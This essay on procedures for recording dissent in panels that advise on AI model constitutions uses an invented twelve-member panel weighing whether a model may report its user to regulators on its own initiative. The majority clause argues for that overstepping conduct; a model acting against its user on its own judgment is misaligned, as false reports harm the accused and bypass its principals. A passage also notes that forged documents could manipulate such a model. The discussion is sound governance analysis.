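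OpenAI's fixed rules on this subject have been narrower than the one in the table. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec barred models from helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views", according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That rule would probably allow the volunteer's letter but could forbid 10,000 versions of it, each written to exploit what the campaign knows about one voter. Models do not always follow even a fixed rule. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification 79 per cent of the time on average and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

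## Rules for handling objections, applied to a model constitution

Engineers, standards bodies, scientific academies and courts all have rules for deciding when a disagreement should stop holding up the work. A panel that advises on a model constitution needs similar rules for who may declare an issue closed, what outsiders can read about it, and how someone can reopen it.

### Four sets of working rules

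The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange data. Anyone can take part, so it has no list of members who could vote. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains the "rough consensus" that IETF working groups seek instead.

A working group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. Suppose an engineer objects that a proposed design is clumsier than an alternative. The others may agree but reply that they already have working code for the proposed design and that switching would be risky. The chair can then close the issue even if the engineer is still unhappy. The engineer is entitled to a reasoned explanation and can appeal. Groups are supposed to make final decisions on their mailing lists, where outsiders can usually find both the objection and the answer.

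Consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, not on how many people take each side. If a hundred people support a design and five warn that it will congest the network, the group has no consensus until somebody answers the warning. Once the group has answered an objection, the objector cannot revive it by recruiting a hundred colleagues to repeat it. Resnick also warns chairs about false agreement, which leaves problems unsolved. It occurs when an objector gives up from exhaustion, or when two people agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals. He admits that many IETF groups do not live up to these principles.

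The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write industrial standards through committees of national delegations. Their joint rules (ISO/IEC, 2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets that description. If it does not, they note the opposition in the minutes and continue. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the opponents have no veto. The national bodies later vote on the draft, and a vote against it counts only if it comes with technical reasons.

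Outsiders learn little about these disputes because participants are not allowed to comment publicly on positions that others took in meetings. A national body can appeal a decision within eight weeks, and work on the draft continues in the meantime. Every standard is due for review within five years of its first edition. If a committee cannot resolve all the technical issues in time, it may publish a provisional document while it works towards a full standard.

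The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and medicine, usually publish unanimous reports. But their *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016) says that committee members should not weaken their conclusions substantially to reach consensus, and that any member may issue a dissenting opinion. Outside experts review each draft. The committee must answer their comments but need not accept them, and one or two independent arbiters judge whether its answers are adequate. The public can read the final report but not the drafts or the reviewers' comments. The Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* says that they do not revise old reports, so reopening a question takes a new study.

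In *Clinical Preventive Services for Women* (2011), a 16-member Institute of Medicine committee advised on which preventive services for women American health insurers should cover without charge. One member, Anthony Lo Sasso, used his right to dissent, objecting that about six months had been too short to review the evidence and warning that bad decisions would probably be irreversible once they became law. The other 15 members replied directly below his dissent. They wrote that the committee had agreed at its first meeting to leave costs aside, that his account of its work contained inaccuracies, and that no other member shared his view of the evidence. The government adopted the committee's recommendations 13 days after the report appeared, according to the Federal Register (2017).

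Constitutional courts decide cases by majority vote, and the judgment binds everyone, including the judges who voted against it. In most European Union countries, those judges may publish separate opinions. I-CONnect's *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions* lists Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Malta as exceptions. Šimáčková (2021), in *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts*, argues that such opinions protect judges' independence and make decisions more legitimate. She helped write the Venice Commission's *Report on Separate Opinions of Constitutional Courts* (2018).

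Judges in a later case can adopt a dissent's reasoning, though the dissent does not reopen the original case. In 1896 John Marshall Harlan was the only US Supreme Court justice to vote against racial segregation on trains, and in 1954 the court unanimously rejected segregation in schools. Beltoft and colleagues cite courts' separate opinions as a precedent for keeping minority formulations in a model constitution.

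### What a developer's panel can borrow

The IETF's rule that a majority may not ignore an objection works well for disputes about facts. If one member of a panel points out that users could exploit a clause, the panel should answer the point even if everyone else likes the clause.

The rule works less well for disputes about values. In Resnick's account, discussion should show either that an objection is valid, so the group changes the design, or that it was only a matter of taste. An objection that a clause would wrong people fits neither description, because the panel cannot disprove it with a test and it is not merely a matter of taste. A chair can confirm that the panel has answered the argument, but not that the answer is correct. The objection therefore belongs in a published dissent, as it would in most constitutional courts. Dang likewise recommends that scientific groups publish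 minority reports when they have not reached consensus.

The National Academies try to avoid projects that would require value judgements. A panel writing a model constitution has to make such judgements, but it can still adopt the Academies' instruction that reviewers check whether a committee's report acknowledges any conclusion based mainly on value judgements and gives reasons for it.

ISO's definition of consensus would give a company too much discretion, because the company's managers could decide that the people affected by a clause were not an important part of the interests concerned. A ban on discussing other members' positions would also make the public rely on leaks, as it did when OpenAI's well-being council objected to erotic conversations. ISO's provisional documents and fixed dates are more useful to a panel that has to publish something before its members agree.

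An ethics council advises a government or legislature, and voters can eventually remove politicians who misuse its advice. A developer's panel advises a company whose users live in many countries and cannot vote out its executives. Users can switch to another model, but this does not help people affected by someone else's use of the original. The company therefore has more reason than a government or legislature to publish its own explanation when it accepts or rejects the panel's advice.

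A company can also change its constitution much faster than a legislature can change a law. Parliament took six years to act on the Warnock report, while a company can revise a clause in weeks. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets the company abandon a compromise before anyone outside notices. A panel could ask the company to give public notice before it changes any contested provision, except in emergencies.

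A developer also cannot leave a question open, as the transplant committee did in 1992, because its model has to respond to requests in the meantime. The panel therefore needs an interim rule as well as a record of the disagreement. The panel should specify which models the rule covers, since a constitution may not apply to all of a developer's models. Carlsmith notes that Claude's constitution applies only to Anthropic's mainline production models.

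Unlike councils, developers can try out a clause before adopting it. People at the IETF trust "running code" more than theoretical designs, and a developer can similarly train models on two versions of a clause and compare how the models behave. The comparison can replace guesses about what each version would cause, though it won't show which behaviour is right.

### A panel of twelve

This invented example uses a procedure inferred from the cases of ethics councils and AI boards, not an established method. A developer asks twelve people whether its model may alert outside authorities to suspected serious wrongdoing without the user's permission. They discuss a case in which the model is organising files for a maker of heart monitors and finds that somebody seems to have altered safety tests to hide failures. Seven would let the model contact the regulator, four would not, and one abstains.

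#### Sorting facts from values

The chair first asks the members what would change their votes. The abstaining member says that only a legislature should decide when a machine may accuse people. She disagrees about the panel's task, so the chair records her reason and asks the company to answer it.

The other eleven had made different guesses about how often the model would be wrong. The chair asks them to vote again under two assumptions about the model's accuracy.

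| | If nine in ten alerts are justified | If one in ten is justified |
|---|---|---|
| The seven who voted to allow alerts | 7 allow | 3 allow, 4 forbid |
| The four who voted to forbid them | 1 allows, 3 forbid | 4 forbid |
| Total | 8 allow, 3 forbid | 3 allow, 8 forbid |

Three members would allow alerts at either level of accuracy and three would forbid them at either level, so their disagreement is about values. The other five would follow the evidence, and there are enough of them to decide the result.

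The evidence may be worse than members expect, because serious wrongdoing is rare. Suppose the model handles ten million business tasks a month and 100 of them involve serious wrongdoing. It detects 90 of the 100, and it raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 innocent tasks, or about 1,000 times. The share of its alerts that are justified is then

90 / (90 + 1,000) = 0.08, or 8 per cent.

For nine in ten alerts to be justified, the model could raise only about ten false alarms in the same ten million tasks, or one in a million. If a model raises no false alarms in *n* innocent tasks, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To be that confident of a rate below one in a million, they would need to run about three million realistic innocent tasks without a false alarm.

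One of the four opponents also points out that someone could plant forged documents in a rival's files to make the model report the rival. The majority has no good answer. Under the IETF's approach, the chair cannot close this issue just because seven people voted for alerts, so it stays on a public list of open problems.

#### Writing the two texts

The panel's report begins with the result: "Seven members would allow the model to alert authorities in narrow circumstances, four would forbid it, and one believes that legislators should decide." Each side then drafts its own clause.

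The majority writes: "The model may report suspected wrongdoing to the responsible authority if it has strong evidence that people face serious physical harm and nobody in the organisation has acted on its warning." The majority's main reason is that patients cannot protect themselves from a danger they do not know about.

The minority writes: "The model must not report its user or the user's organisation to outsiders on its own initiative. It should explain its concern, refuse to help hide the problem, and leave any report to a person." Three of the minority's four members argue that an accusation needs a human accuser whom the accused can question and hold responsible. The fourth adds a sentence saying that she objects only to the likely number of false alarms. Each side also writes a short reply to the other, as Lo Sasso's colleagues did.

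#### Choosing an interim rule

The panel has to decide what the model should do until the dispute ends. It compares the two possible errors by asking whom each would harm and whether anyone could undo the harm.

If the model makes a false report, the accused may face an investigation or lose their job, and a later apology may not repair their reputation. If it fails to report real wrongdoing, patients may die. Neither the accused nor the patients agreed to take the risk. Either mistake may do irreversible harm, so reversibility alone is not a reason for the model to stay silent. A panel that considered only false accusations would be taking the minority's side without admitting it.

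But if the model wrongly stays silent, an employee, auditor or inspector may still discover the altered tests, whereas nobody can fully withdraw a false accusation once an authority has received it. The same model also works for thousands of organisations, so a flaw in its judgement could produce many false reports before the company noticed.

These considerations favour a compromise between the two texts: "The model stops the task, tells the user why, and alerts any internal safety contact the organisation has named. It does not contact outsiders on its own initiative, but it may help a person who wants to write a report." The four majority members whose votes depend on accuracy can accept this rule until they have better evidence, so it passes eight to three, again with one abstention.

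The rule has a serious weakness. If the user is the person who altered the tests, a warning gives them time to destroy the evidence. The three members who would allow alerts at any level of accuracy will say that the rule fails where patients most need help, and they may be right. The panel should print their criticism beside the rule.

The company puts only the interim rule in the text it uses to create and grade training data, so the grading model does not have to choose between rival clauses. The company publishes the majority and minority clauses in the public record and marks the interim rule as provisional, so that users know the behaviour is intended but the question is open.

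#### Setting a review trigger

The panel schedules a review in six months, since ISO's five years would outlast several generations of models. It also agrees to meet earlier in any of these cases:

- independent tests suggest that at least nine in ten alerts would be justified;
- investigators find that the model's silence contributed to serious harm;
- a legislature passes a law on reports made by AI systems.

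If the test results were good, the eleven voting members would reconsider the rule, which would not change automatically. Eight of them have already said they would allow alerts, but the problem of forged documents would still need an answer. If the company misses the review date, the interim rule should continue, because a model must have some rule. But the company should have to announce and explain the delay, and any member should be able to complain to an arbiter outside the company.

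The panel should be somewhat suspicious of its own estimates of how easily a decision can be reversed. Lo Sasso expected coverage decisions to be hard to reverse, but six years later the government let many more employers opt out of covering contraception, which was on the committee's list. Members can make such predictions easier to check by naming who could undo a decision and how long it would take.

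### Objections to the procedure

People in power can quote a published dissent selectively. Officials did something similar with the votes of the fetal tissue panel and of Austria's commission. When the American government widened the exemptions for contraception in 2017, it quoted Lo Sasso's criticisms at length in its account of the policy's history. It also quoted what the other 15 members had written about costs, but left out their statements that his account was inaccurate and that none of them shared his view. The government did note that he was one of 16 members, and said in a footnote that it did not endorse his remarks. His dissent probably made little difference, because the government based its case for the exemptions mainly on religious freedom.

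The best protection against selective quotation is to print the vote, the dissent and the majority's reply together, so that readers can check any quotation. A company could still cite the minority to justify something it already wanted to do. But a company can also ignore a unanimous panel, as OpenAI did for months, and if the majority's text is published, the company at least has to explain itself to anyone who reads both that text and the dissent. The risk is therefore a reason to write the record carefully rather than keep it secret.

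Named dissenters may face pressure. Judges on the EU's Court of Justice depend on their governments for reappointment every six years, which is one argument for the court's practice of not publishing separate opinions. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights serve a single nine-year term and may sign their dissents. A panel could likewise give its members fixed terms that the company cannot renew or cut short. It could also publish the number of dissenters and let each choose whether to be named.

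These measures protect outside experts reasonably well. They protect employees much less, because managers control their pay and promotion and can probably guess who wrote an unsigned objection on a panel of twelve. No internal rule solves that problem, so a company that wants candid dissent should fill most of the seats with people who neither work for it nor expect to.

Minority texts may also multiply until nobody reads them. One remedy comes from an American commission on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Its *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)* required dissenters to give their names, explain why they had voted against a specific recommendation and keep to one page, even if several wrote together. A developer's panel could add ISO's requirement that a vote against a text come with reasons, and ask each dissenter to propose alternative wording.

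A one-page limit would have excluded the long 1988 dissent that forced the fetal tissue panel to justify its own answers. The constitution panel could therefore print one page in its report and publish longer arguments separately. It also needs enough time to consider them. In Beltoft and colleagues' simulation, the committee could handle only 20 proposals and claims per round, so an average of 465 were still waiting at the end even when every participant was honest. If the panel limits length and has a realistic workload, the number of minority texts should be manageable.

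The hardest objection to answer is that a company may use the record only for show. It could appoint a distinguished panel, publish every dissent and then do what it had always planned. Beltoft and colleagues call this "participation washing" and concede that it is "hard to prevent by design". They draw on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks ways of involving the public by how much power people gain. The ladder classes consultation without any duty to act on the advice as tokenism.

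A company can make it harder to use an expert body only for show by promising in advance to answer each recommendation in writing before releasing a model that the recommendation affects. The law that created the National Commission of 1974 put a similar duty on the health secretary. Outsiders could then count how many recommendations the company adopted and test whether its models follow the interim rules it announced. If the company rejected every recommendation that would have cost it money, they would have good reason to doubt its sincerity.

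But Congress imposed the 1974 duty, whereas a company can withdraw a promise it made only to itself. Axon had agreed to consult its board before it announced the Taser drone, and nine members could do nothing about the breach except resign. A law, or a contract with an independent body, could make the duty to reply enforceable. But no dissent procedure, even an enforceable one, can make the company follow the advice while it keeps the final decision.
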